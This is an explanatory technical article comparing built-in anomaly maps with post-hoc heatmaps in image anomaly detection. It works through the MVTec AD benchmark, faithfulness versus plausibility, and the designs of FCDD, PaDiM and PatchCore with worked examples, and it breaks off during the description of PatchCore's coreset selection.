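# Built-in anomaly maps and post-hoc heatmaps: which shows what an image anomaly detector relies on?

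## What is a built-in anomaly map, and what is a heatmap added afterwards?

Image anomaly detection means finding images that differ from what is normal for their kind, such as a photo of a scratched metal nut, a cut carpet or a bottle with dirt inside. It is used in fields from industrial inspection to medical diagnosis. A detector gives each image a number, the anomaly score, which is higher for more abnormal images. Many detectors also come with a coloured overlay that is brightest where the image seems abnormal. An inspector who sees the bright patch on the scratch will probably conclude that the scratch caused the nut's high score.

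That conclusion is sometimes wrong, and how far to trust it depends partly on where the overlay came from. Some detectors compute a grid of local scores on the way to the image's score, and the overlay displays that grid, which is called a built-in anomaly map. Other detectors output only the image's score, so a separate procedure runs after the decision and attributes the score to regions of the image. This produces a post-hoc heatmap, which looks like a built-in map on a screen.

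### Learning from normal images

A program that separates cats from dogs learns from many labelled pictures of both. But a factory usually has plenty of pictures of good nuts and very few of bad ones, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance. So developers normally train an anomaly detector on normal images only and treat whatever deviates from them as suspect.

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give this idea a precise form. They suppose that normal images follow a probability distribution with density $p^+(x)$, and they define the anomalies as

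$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\},$$

the images whose density lies at or below some small threshold $\tau$. Nobody knows this density for photographs of nuts, so a detector has to estimate it, or at least estimate something that ranks images in the same order. One choice of score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density. Many detectors skip the density and measure how far an image lies from the normal training images, but the resulting number serves the same purpose.

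The review also distinguishes low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among pictures of cats. Maps suit low-level anomalies best because a person can outline the cut, whereas the dog is anomalous more or less all over.

A factory that uses a detector must pick a cut-off score above which to reject a part. Researchers comparing detectors usually avoid that choice by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal items the detector catches against the share of normal items it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a random abnormal item scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

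Image-level AUROC uses one score per image and measures whether defective parts rank above good ones. Pixel-level AUROC uses the map's value at every pixel of every test image and measures whether pixels inside the defects get higher values than pixels outside. It therefore requires both a map and defects marked by a person.

### MVTec AD, the usual test bed

Most of the evidence about anomaly maps comes from one collection of photographs, MVTec AD. *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021) describes its 5,354 images, which cover ten categories of objects, such as bottles, cables and screws, and five of textures, such as leather and wood. The 3,629 training images show no defects. The 1,725 test images comprise 467 good and 1,258 defective ones, with 73 types of defect. In the metal nut category, a detector is trained on 220 good nuts and tested on 22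 good and 93 defective ones. Of the defective nuts, 23 are scratched and the rest are bent, discoloured or flipped. Image-level AUROC for this category is the share of the 2,046 pairs of one defective and one good nut in which the defective nut scores higher.

For every defective image, the dataset includes a mask that labels each pixel as anomalous or not. Bergmann and colleagues made the defects by hand and kept them to small regions so that they could outline them precisely. They labelled most doubtful pixels at the border of a defect as anomalous, and where a part was missing, they masked the place where it should be. The mask records where people judged the defect to be, and does not depend on which detector is being tested.

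Only 2.7% of the test pixels are anomalous, so a map can score well on pixel-level AUROC even if most of the pixels it marks are normal. For example, marking every defective pixel and a tenth of the normal ones looks excellent on the curve, yet the map then marks more than three normal pixels for every defective one. Bergmann and colleagues therefore measure the area only up to a false positive rate of 30% and rescale it, which makes their pixel figures lower than those other researchers get from the whole curve. They also note that counting pixels favours large defects, since finding one large defect can make up for missing many small ones.

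*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) calls MVTec AD the standard benchmark and, following the usual practice, treats each category as a separate dataset and averages the results. So "a detector's AUROC on MVTec AD" generally means the average for 15 detectors, each trained on one kind of product. The photographs come from a highly controlled setting, with steady lighting for most categories. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, has since released a successor, MVTec AD 2, with eight new scenarios and more than 8,000 images. Its test images include lighting that the training images may lack.

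### One scratched nut, two routes to a map

To build an anomaly map for a photograph of one of the scratched nuts, a detector typically feeds the photograph to a network already trained on general photographs. The network produces a grid of vectors, one patch feature for each position. The detector compares each patch feature with what it learned from good nuts, and the size of the mismatch becomes that position's local score. PaDiM and PatchCore, two widely used detectors, work roughly like this, while fully convolutional data description (FCDD) trains a network to output the grid of local scores directly. An aggregation rule then turns the grid into one score for the image.

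The choice of rule can reverse the order in which a detector ranks two nuts. Suppose a map has only 16 cells, and the two cells on the scratch have local scores of 0.9 and 0.8 while the other fourteen have 0.1 each. The nut scores 0.9 if the detector takes the maximum and 3.1 if it takes the sum. Now suppose a good nut with a slightly dull finish gets 0.2 in every cell. Its maximum is 0.2, far below the scratched nut's, but its sum is 3.2, slightly above. A person who sees only the maps therefore cannot tell which nut the detector will reject.

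Researchers sometimes add the aggregation rule themselves. In *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) used a student–teacher detector, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a pretrained "teacher" on normal images and fails to imitate it on defects. This detector outputs only a map of where the imitation fails, so they averaged the map to get a score for the whole image.

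A cell of a map can also be influenced by more of the image than the small square it covers. The part of the image that can influence it is called its receptive field. The student–teacher detector that Bergmann and colleagues tested combines networks with receptive fields 17, 33 and 65 pixels wide, on images 256 pixels wide, so the largest field covers about 6% of the image. A bright cell means that something in its receptive field raised the local score, and the scratch may lie near the edge of that field, not under the cell. Limited receptive fields can also cause a detector to miss defects. The same detector missed an absent transistor leg, which Bergmann and colleagues attributed to its lack of global context.

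Autoencoders belong on the built-in route too, although they look rather different. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. After training on good nuts only, it should rebuild a scratched nut badly where the scratch is. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, write its usual score as

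$$o(x) = \lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 = \sum_i (r_i(x) - x_i)^2,$$

where $r(x)$ is the rebuilt image and $i$ runs over the pixel values. The squared errors form a map, and they add up exactly to the score. The arithmetic leaves nothing out, but each rebuilt pixel depends on a code that summarises the whole image (128 numbers, in the version that Bergmann and colleagues tested). The receptive field of one cell can therefore be the entire picture. The error map tells an inspector where the rebuilding went wrong and leaves open which pixels made it go wrong. The rebuilt images also tend to be blurry, so the outline of a hazelnut or the bristles of a toothbrush can light up with no defect there.

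Another kind of detector turns the same photograph into one vector and measures how far it lies from a central point, close to which training has placed the vectors of good nuts. The output is a single number, say 3.1, with no information about location. Getting a heatmap requires an attribution method, which divides a model's output among its input features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for instance, passes the 3.1 backwards through the network layer by layer, keeping the total roughly constant, until every pixel has a share of it. Other methods alter parts of the image and record how the score changes.

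A detector with a built-in anomaly map computes its score from that map, so a different map can mean a different score. A post-hoc heatmap has no effect on the score. The detector would have rejected the nut without one, and two attribution methods can produce different heatmaps for the same score of 3.1.

A detector can have both kinds of map, since anyone can run an attribution method on one that already has a built-in map, as Tritscher and colleagues did with theirs. The terms used in the literature don't reliably show which kind a map is. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) discusses FCDD among methods with post-hoc attention maps, even though FCDD computes its map before its score.

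### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

People want maps partly to catch detectors that get the right answer by relying on a shortcut, a feature that works on the available data but fails when conditions change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates this reliance with the Clever Hans effect, a correct prediction made for the wrong reason. Machine learning researchers named the effect after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic until investigators found that he was responding to unintended gestures from the people around him.

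The best-known example is an ordinary image classifier that recognised horses very well on a standard test set. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed that it was relying on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the same tags.

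It is less obvious how an anomaly detector could come to rely on an irrelevant feature, since its training set contains no defects for a tag to coincide with. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) argue that the fault lies mostly in how the detectors are built, not in the data. For example, a detector that adds up differences over all pixels reacts to the grain of wood as well as to the holes in it. Standard validation does not reveal this, and they warn that the errors may appear only after deployment, when something minor about the input images changes.

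### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map can expose a shortcut only if it reflects what the score depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their distinction, made for language software, also applies to images. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) apply it to medical heatmaps. They measure plausibility by how much a heatmap overlaps the lesion marked in the ground truth, and distinguish it from fidelity, which is how well the heatmap matches the model's internal mechanisms.

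A heatmap added afterwards can highlight a defect that the detector does not rely on, as an invented example shows. A plant photographs its good nuts under one lamp and its scratched nuts under a brighter one. The detector computes only the average brightness of each picture and scores each nut by its distance from the average for good nuts. Every scratched nut scores higher than every good one, so the image-level AUROC is 1. Someone then adds a heatmap procedure that highlights thin bright lines regardless of the model. The scratch is the only such line on these nuts, so the heatmap matches the mask almost perfectly. But retouching the scratch out of the photograph barely changes the score, while dimming the lamp brings it down to normal.

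This heatmap is highly plausible but not at all faithful. A faithful map of this detector would spread evenly over the picture and match the masks no better than chance.

Pixel-level AUROC against masks therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use labels from people, because such labels reflect what the model ought to do. They also argue that models with built-in explanations need their claim to be interpretable tested like any other. The 16-cell map from earlier shows why. Both cells on the scratch outrank all the others, so the pixel-level AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet if the detector sums the cells, the fourteen cells off the scratch contribute 1.4 of the 3.1 points, or 45% of the score. AUROC does not reflect this contribution because it depends only on the order of the values.

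Testing a map's faithfulness means changing the image and measuring how the score changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which covers detectors of AI-generated pictures, accepts a map as an explanation only if deleting the region it highlights changes the score more than deleting the region picked by a trivial control, such as a random map. It separately reports how well maps agree with masks.

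The two measures can favour different maps. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared six kinds of map on autoencoders for sound. A saliency map agreed best with the labelled anomalies, with an F-score of 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match). The plain error map did best on faithfulness, which the study measured by replacing the highlighted regions with the autoencoder's own reconstruction and recording how far the error fell. That test probably favours error maps, because it substitutes the reconstruction where the error was largest, but the disagreement still shows that one measure cannot replace the other.

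Some papers nevertheless use the word "faithfulness" for agreement with the ground truth. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) evaluates written explanations of anomalies by extracting the stated type and location of a defect and checking them against the annotations. A location counts as correct if it overlaps the mask on a three-by-three grid. The resulting "faithfulness" score measures whether the explanation is true of the nut. It doesn't test how the model reached its verdict, so a model that relied on the brightness of the lamp could get full marks for describing the scratch. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) likewise calls its explanations largely faithful because the type of anomaly they indicate matches the true type in 73.8% of cases. Those explanations do reuse the detector's own scores, which is a reason to expect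 some faithfulness, but the 73.8% measures how often the indicated type is right.

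## How does fully convolutional data description make the map and the score one object?

FCDD is based on detectors that have no map and score a photograph by the distance between a single vector and a central point. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) changed that design so that each number in the network's output belongs to one region of the photograph and the anomaly score is a plain sum over regions. The terms of that sum, laid out as a grid, are the built-in anomaly map.

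### A distance without a location

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced the ancestor, which they called Deep SVDD (support vector data description). They train a neural network on normal images so that its output vectors gather around a centre $c$. Writing $\phi(x;W)$ for the output on image $x$ and $W$ for the network's weights, the simpler of their two versions minimises

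$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is the average squared distance of the $n$ training images from the centre, plus a penalty that keeps the weights of each layer $\ell$ small. To put every good nut near one point, the network has to pick out what good nuts have in common. A scratched nut should lack some of this and land further away, so the score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre.

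This objective has a useless solution in which all the weights are zero, every image produces the same output, and the centre sits at that output, so every distance is zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. To avoid it, they fix the centre before training, usually at the average output of the untrained network, and leave out bias terms, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input.

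The squared distance is a sum with one term for each coordinate of the output vector, but the coordinates don't correspond to places in the photograph. Networks of this kind usually end in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every position of the previous layer, so each coordinate can depend on the whole photograph. If the third coordinate accounts for 2.0 of a score of 3.1, an inspector still doesn't know where on the nut to look.

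FCDD also inherits from the hypersphere classifier, a later version that trains on abnormal images as well as normal ones. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They treat detection as a two-class problem and set the probability that an image is normal to $\exp(-h)$, where $h$ measures how far its output lies from the centre. The probability is 1 at the centre and about 0.05 at $h=3$. The usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is then $h$ for a normal image and $-\log(1-\exp(-h))$ for an anomalous one.

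For $h$ they tried several functions and got the best results from the pseudo-Huber function,

$$h(a)=\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+1}-1,$$

which behaves like half the squared distance close to the centre and grows roughly in a straight line further out. Extreme images therefore affect training less than they would with a squared distance. The hypersphere classifier still returns one number per image, with no location.

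### One number per region

FCDD drops the fully connected layers and keeps only convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, and pooling, which summarises small neighbourhoods. Each output then depends only on a limited window of the image, called its receptive field. The outputs keep the same arrangement as their windows, so the bottom-left output has its window in the bottom-left of the image.

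For MVTec AD, the network takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a grid of 28 by 28 cells, with one number in each. Each cell has a receptive field 62 pixels square, about 8% of the photograph. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart, so they overlap heavily and a single scratch usually affects many cells. The early layers come from VGG11, a standard network pretrained on the ImageNet collection of general photographs. Liznerski and colleagues freeze these layers and train only the later ones.

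If $\phi(X)$ is now the output grid for image $X$, the map is

$$A(X)=\sqrt{\phi(X)^2+1}-1,$$

worked out separately for each cell, and the score is $\lVert A(X)\rVert_1$, the sum of all the cells. This is the pseudo-Huber function again. The centre seems to have vanished from the formula, but the network's last layer contains it as a bias term, so $\phi(X)$ already measures how far each cell lies from the centre. A cell can deviate upwards or downwards, and both directions add to the score.

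A grid of 2 by 2 cells is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the network's output for a scratched nut is

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ -0.75 & 2.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left cell gives $\sqrt{0+1}-1=0$. The two cells at 0.75 and −0.75 both give $\sqrt{0.5625+1}-1=0.25$, and the bottom-right cell gives $\sqrt{5.76+1}-1=1.6$. So

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

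and the score is 2.1. The bottom-right cell contributes 1.6 of it, or 76%. If that cell fell to zero and the others stayed the same, the score would drop by exactly 1.6.

FCDD's score splits among the cells because FCDD applies the pseudo-Huber function to each cell and then adds the results. Removing the fully connected layers would not have been enough. The hypersphere classifier applies the function once, to the length of the whole vector, and for the same four numbers that gives $\sqrt{6.885+1}-1\approx1.81$. Setting the largest number to zero lowers this score by 1.35, and setting the other three to zero lowers it by 0.21. These reductions add up to 1.56, not 1.81, so the score doesn't split exactly among the cells.

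Because the map is tied directly to the score, Liznerski and colleagues expected it to be harder to manipulate than a heatmap computed afterwards, but they left testing this to later work.

### Enlarging the map

A 28 by 28 grid looks coarse on top of a photograph. A network could learn to enlarge it if trained on masks, but a developer with only good nuts has none, so Liznerski and colleagues use a fixed rule. For each cell, they place a Gaussian bump, scaled by the cell's value, at the centre pixel of its receptive field. Adding up the bumps gives a map as large as the photograph.

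The bump is bell-shaped because pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually influence the cell much more than pixels at its edge, and the influence falls off in roughly that shape. The bump's location is still a guess, since it can be up to 31 pixels, in each direction, from the scratch that raised the cell's value. Developers also have to choose the bump's width, which affects how well the map agrees with the masks. The paper uses a standard deviation of 12 pixels for MVTec AD.

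The score comes from the small grid, before it is enlarged. Enlargement spreads each cell's value over the pixels with a Gaussian that sums to 1, so the enlarged map also adds up to roughly the score. Some of the total is lost where a Gaussian extends past the edge of the image.

To make the MVTec AD maps readable, Liznerski and colleagues scaled each map against its own values and gave the strongest colour to everything above the 97th percentile. About 3% of the pixels in every picture therefore get that colour, even if the nut is flawless. An inspector can compare two nuts by their scores but not by how red their overlays look.

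### The training objective

FCDD puts the average cell value into the hypersphere classifier's loss in place of the distance. With $y_i=1$ for an anomalous training image, $y_i=0$ for a normal one and a grid of $u$ by $v$ cells, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1-y_i)\,\frac{\lVert A(X_i)\rVert_1}{u\,v}-y_i\log\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert A(X_i)\rVert_1}{u\,v}\right)\right)\right].$$

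Only one of the two loss terms applies to each image. For a normal image, the loss is the average of its cells, so training pushes the cells towards zero. In the worked example, the average is 2.1 / 4 = 0.525, which would be the loss if the nut were good.

If the nut is labelled "anomalous", the loss is $-\log(1-\exp(-0.525))$, or about 0.90. It falls to 0.05 if the average cell value rises to 3, and grows without limit as the average approaches zero. This prevents collapse, since a network that returned zero for everything would have an infinite loss on the anomalies. FCDD can therefore learn the centre during training, which Deep SVDD could not.

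Dividing by the number of cells keeps the loss on a similar scale for grids of different sizes. It doesn't change how a detector ranks images, because the detector's grid has the same number of cells for every image.

The map can show where a defect is, even though the labels apply to whole images, because the network applies the same weights to every window. A patch of clean metal therefore gets nearly the same value wherever it appears. Good nuts contain thousands of such patches, and training on them pushes that value towards zero. A patch can keep a high value without adding much to the loss only if it contains something that good nuts lack. Training on an anomalous image also pushes hardest on cells that already have high values. The upward push on a cell is proportional to $\phi/\sqrt{\phi^2+1}$, which is 0.92 for the cell at 2.4, 0.6 for a cell at 0.75 and 0 for a cell at 0.

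The detector can lower its loss by responding to any feature that appears in the anomalous training images but not in the normal ones, even if that feature isn't the defect. In the paper's experiment with horse photographs, the feature was sometimes a watermark.

### Where the training anomalies come from

When real anomalies are scarce, training anomalies can come from a large auxiliary collection of images. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed this and found that it helped detectors recognize anomalies they had never seen. Liznerski and colleagues do this when the task is to tell one kind of object from others. When the normal class is "airplane" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the training anomalies come from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. During training, each normal image has a 50% chance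 of being replaced by a random anomaly, so the two groups are about equally large.

Very few outliers can be enough for this kind of task. Ruff and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier trained with only 64 random photographs as anomalies beat the best earlier methods on an ImageNet benchmark.

Random photographs are much less useful for finding scratches. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained the hypersphere classifier for MVTec AD with a huge set of ImageNet photographs as the anomalies, and it reached an AUROC of only about 0.70. PatchCore, which uses no anomalies, scores about 0.99. Learning to tell a nut from a cat or a truck evidently doesn't help much in telling a good nut from a scratched one.

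For MVTec AD, FCDD therefore makes synthetic defects by adding coloured blobs to photographs of good products. Liznerski and colleagues call this "confetti noise". The blobs are small and local, like real defects, but they don't look much like scratches or dents.

In a reproducibility report on FCDD, Bertoldo and Decencière (2022) point out that a photograph with a few confetti blobs on it is labeled anomalous as a whole, although most of it still shows a good product. The same clean patch can then appear in both normal and anomalous images, and training pushes its value down in the former and up in the latter. The blobs also land on the background, where real defects don't occur. They tracked pixel-level AUROC on the test images during training. For carpet, it peaked early in some runs and then fell, presumably because the network was getting better at finding confetti at the expense of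 real damage. Hazelnut often came close to its best result within a few passes over the data, which suggests that much of the performance came from the pretrained layers.

A third source of anomalies is a handful of real defects. Liznerski and colleagues took one defective image for each type of defect, which gave 3 to 8 images per category, and used their masks in training. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 where the mask marks pixel $j$ of image $i$ as defective, $A'$ is the enlarged map and $m$ is the number of pixels, each image's loss becomes

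$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-Y_{ij})A'_{ij}-\log\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}Y_{ij}A'_{ij}\right)\right).$$

The sum over unmarked pixels lowers the map at those pixels, and the logarithm raises it inside the defect. As written, the logarithm is infinite for an image with an empty mask, so that term only makes sense for images with marked pixels. Clean patches on a defective nut now count as normal, which removes the conflict that confetti creates.

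Training on masks brings a map closer to the regions people mark as anomalous, which normally makes it more plausible but not more faithful. Tuning a separate heatmap procedure to match the masks, for example, would leave the detector unchanged. FCDD's score is the sum of its map, so training on masks also changes what the score depends on.

### What the restriction costs

One might expect a network whose outputs each depend on a single window of the image to detect anomalies less well than one that can combine evidence from the whole image. Liznerski and colleagues tested this by treating each class of a collection in turn as normal and the other classes as anomalies. The table gives the average image-level AUROC, along with their 2022 results with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

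| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (30 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FCDD | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Hypersphere classifier | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CLIP, no further training | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers | 0.996 | 0.999 |

On ImageNet, fully convolutional data description ranks 6% of pairs of normal and anomalous images in the wrong order, twice the hypersphere classifier's 3%. The gap is much larger for some classes. With toasters as the normal class, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79. The ImageNet figures are a better guide than those for CIFAR-10 because both detectors drew their outliers from the same source. On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier trained against a different and much larger collection of outliers, 80 Million Tiny Images.

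FCDD did worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, where it reached 0.89 while Deep SVDD reached 0.93 without training on any outliers. So the restriction, or something else about FCDD's design, can hurt detection more than the ImageNet figures suggest.

In return for the loss, a developer gets a map without a second procedure. Gradient-based heatmaps of the hypersphere classifier were mostly blobs in the middle of the image.

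CLIP has since outperformed both detectors on these benchmarks. Without further training, it scores an image by comparing it with two captions, one naming the normal class and the other reading "a photo of something". This produces a single score and no map.

### Agreement with the masks, then and now

On MVTec AD, FCDD trained with confetti as the only anomalies had an average pixel-level AUROC of 0.92 over the 15 categories, against 0.89 for the best earlier methods. When trained with a few real defects and their masks, it averaged 0.96. Metal nuts rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and pills gained the most, from 0.81 to 0.97.

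Bertoldo and Decencière reran these experiments with the original code and got results within 2 percentage points in every category. They were more doubtful that FCDD had set a new record. An average over 15 categories can hide which method usually does best, so they ranked the methods within each category and averaged the ranks. An autoencoder-based method called gradient descent reconstruction then ranked above the confetti-trained FCDD, despite its lower average AUROC. They also counted at least five newer papers that claimed an AUROC above 0.98.

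Researchers still build on FCDD. *Disaster Anomaly Detector via Deeper FCDDs for Explainable Initial Responses* (2023) applies it to photographs of fires, floods and collapsed buildings, and finds that a deeper pretrained network, VGG16, consistently does better than a shallow one. *Explainable Deep Anomaly Detection with Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Robotic Sewer Inspection* (2025) combines FCDD's scores over time as a robot moves through a pipe. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) extends the network to produce a separate map for each type of anomaly, and each type's score is the sum of its map.

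On MVTec AD, newer detectors outperform FCDD. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports a pixel-level AUROC of 0.986 and an image-level AUROC of 0.999, using one model for all 15 categories, and suggests that the benchmark may be nearly saturated. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports almost the same figures for another recent detector, 0.985 and 0.997. When that detector was retrained on the harder MVTec AD 2, its image-level AUROC dropped to 0.63, while its pixel-level AUROC was still 0.88. A detector's maps can therefore agree fairly well with the masks even when the detector is not much better than chance at identifying defective products.

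Both of these newer detectors also have built-in maps, but their image score is the average of the highest 1% of pixels, while FCDD adds up the whole map. The other 99% of pixels therefore have no direct effect on the newer detectors' scores.

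## How do PaDiM and PatchCore get a map and a score from patch distances?

Like FCDD, PaDiM (short for patch distribution modeling) and PatchCore compute their map before their score, but they don't train a network or need anomalies for training. They use a pretrained network with fixed weights and store a summary of the patch features it outputs for good products. The distances between a new photograph's patch features and that summary form the map, and the image's score comes from the largest distance.

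### Patch features and the choice of layers

Both detectors normally use a ResNet, a convolutional network whose layers fall into four main blocks. Each block outputs a grid of vectors, and later blocks have coarser grids. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the second block of the WideResNet-50 version outputs a 28 by 28 grid with 512 numbers per cell, and the third outputs a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024.

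PatchCore takes its patch features from the network's second and third blocks. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PatchCore, gives two reasons for not using the last block. Its grid is too coarse to keep local detail, and its features are specialised for sorting ImageNet photographs into categories, which has little to do with finding scratches. In the first block, each cell depends on too little of the photograph. In the paper's tests, PatchCore already did very well with the second block alone and did best with the second and third together. To join them, it enlarges the coarser grid to 28 by 28 and combines the two vectors at each cell.

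PaDiM joins the features from the first three blocks of its network before measuring any distance. Using a smaller network, ResNet-18, *PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) reports pixel-level AUROCs on MVTec AD of 0.948, 0.957 and 0.957 for the three blocks used separately, 0.960 for the sum of their maps, and 0.971 for the joined features. Joining does better because it also captures which features from different blocks normally vary together.

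### PaDiM: one Gaussian per position

Suppose there are $N$ photographs of good nuts. Each has a patch feature at position $(i,j)$ of the grid, which makes $N$ vectors $x_{ij}^1,\dots,x_{ij}^N$ for that position. Defard and colleagues assume that these vectors follow a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Its centre is their average, $\mu_{ij}$, and its shape is the covariance matrix

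$$\Sigma_{ij}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_{ij}^k-\mu_{ij})(x_{ij}^k-\mu_{ij})^{\mathsf T}+\epsilon I .$$

The matrix records how much each feature varies among good nuts and which features vary together. The last term adds a small constant, $\epsilon=0.01$, to every variance. PaDiM has to invert the matrix, which is often impossible without this term. For example, a covariance matrix for 550 features estimated from 220 nuts has a rank of at most 219, so it has no inverse.

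The local score of a new patch feature is its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian at the same position:

$$M(x_{ij})=\sqrt{(x_{ij}-\mu_{ij})^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_{ij}^{-1}\,(x_{ij}-\mu_{ij})}.$$

This distance measures a deviation relative to how much good products normally vary. Take two uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 2 among good nuts and the other with 0.5. A patch that is off by 1 gets a distance of 0.5 if the deviation is in the first feature and 2 if it is in the second. If the first feature tracks how shiny the metal is, PaDiM gives a slightly shinier nut only a small distance. The image's score is the maximum of $M$ over all positions.

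The joined features are long, with 448 numbers per position for ResNet-18, and the size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of that length. Defard and colleagues therefore keep only some of the features, picked at random. With 100 random features, the pixel-level AUROC fell only from 0.971 to 0.967. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, gave 0.935 with the same number of dimensions. The directions in which good nuts differ most aren't necessarily the ones that separate good nuts from scratched ones.

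Even so, the matrices take up space. The version with 100 features needs 0.17 GB of memory on MVTec AD, and the one with 550 needs 3.8 GB. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues, 2026) includes a variant called PaDiM-Lite in a benchmark for small devices. PaDiM-Lite keeps only the variance of each feature, so it has no matrix to invert, but it loses the correlations that made the joined features better than separate maps.

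### Why PaDiM needs aligned images

PaDiM compares each patch feature only with training features from the same position. This works if every nut lies in the same place and at the same angle. If a flawless nut sits a little to the left, some positions that normally show metal show background instead, and their distances rise.

Training on misaligned photographs only partly solves the problem. The same position then shows metal in some photographs and background in others, and one bell curve has to cover both. The curve becomes so wide that real defects stand out less.

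Most objects in MVTec AD are centred and aligned. To test PaDiM on less aligned images, Defard and colleagues rotated the training and test photographs by up to 10 degrees and cropped them at random. Pixel-level AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.922. AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, fell much further, from 0.921 to 0.731. Per-region overlap is the share of each connected defective region's pixels that the map catches, averaged over regions so that each counts equally, whatever its size. The curve plots this average against the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged as the cut-off loosens, usually up to 30%. A perfect map scores 1.

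Misalignment probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the AU-PRO for textures also fell, from 0.932 to 0.779, and a texture such as leather has no fixed layout to disturb. PaDiM also still beat the two other detectors in the test, including SPADE, an earlier detector that looks up the nearest stored features of good products instead of fitting a Gaussian at each position. So PaDiM handles modest misalignment better than its design suggests, though not as well as aligned images. It also needs all images to have the same shape, and Roth and colleagues note that it can't be applied directly to a collection of magnetic tile photographs of varying sizes.

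### PatchCore: one memory bank for every position

PatchCore ignores a patch's position. It puts the patch features of all good photographs into one collection, the memory bank, and compares each new patch feature with the whole collection. A nut's edge can match a similar edge anywhere in any training photograph. The drawback is that a normal-looking patch in the wrong place can also have a close match.

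Before storing a feature, PatchCore averages the features in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood around each cell. Each stored vector therefore reflects a larger part of the photograph and is less affected by small shifts, but the grid stays at 28 by 28. Roth and colleagues tried several neighbourhood sizes, and 3 by 3 gave the best detection.

A grid of this size has 784 cells, so 220 good nuts produce 172,480 patch features. Searching all of them for every patch of every new photograph is slow. PatchCore therefore keeps a small subset, called a coreset, often just 1% of the features. Ideally, this would be the subset

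$$\mathcal{M}_C^*=\underset{\mathcal{M}_C\subset\mathcal{M}}{\arg\min}\;\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\;\min_{n\in\mathcal{M}_C}\lVert m-n\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the full bank and $\mathcal{M}_C$ a candidate subset of the chosen size. For each feature in the full bank, the formula takes the distance to the nearest feature that was kept. It then chooses the subset for which the largest of these distances is as small as possible.

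Finding the exact answer takes too much computation, so PatchCore uses a greedy approximation. It repeatedly adds the feature furthest from everything it has kept so far. To speed this up, it measures these distances on copies of the features shortened by a random linear projection.

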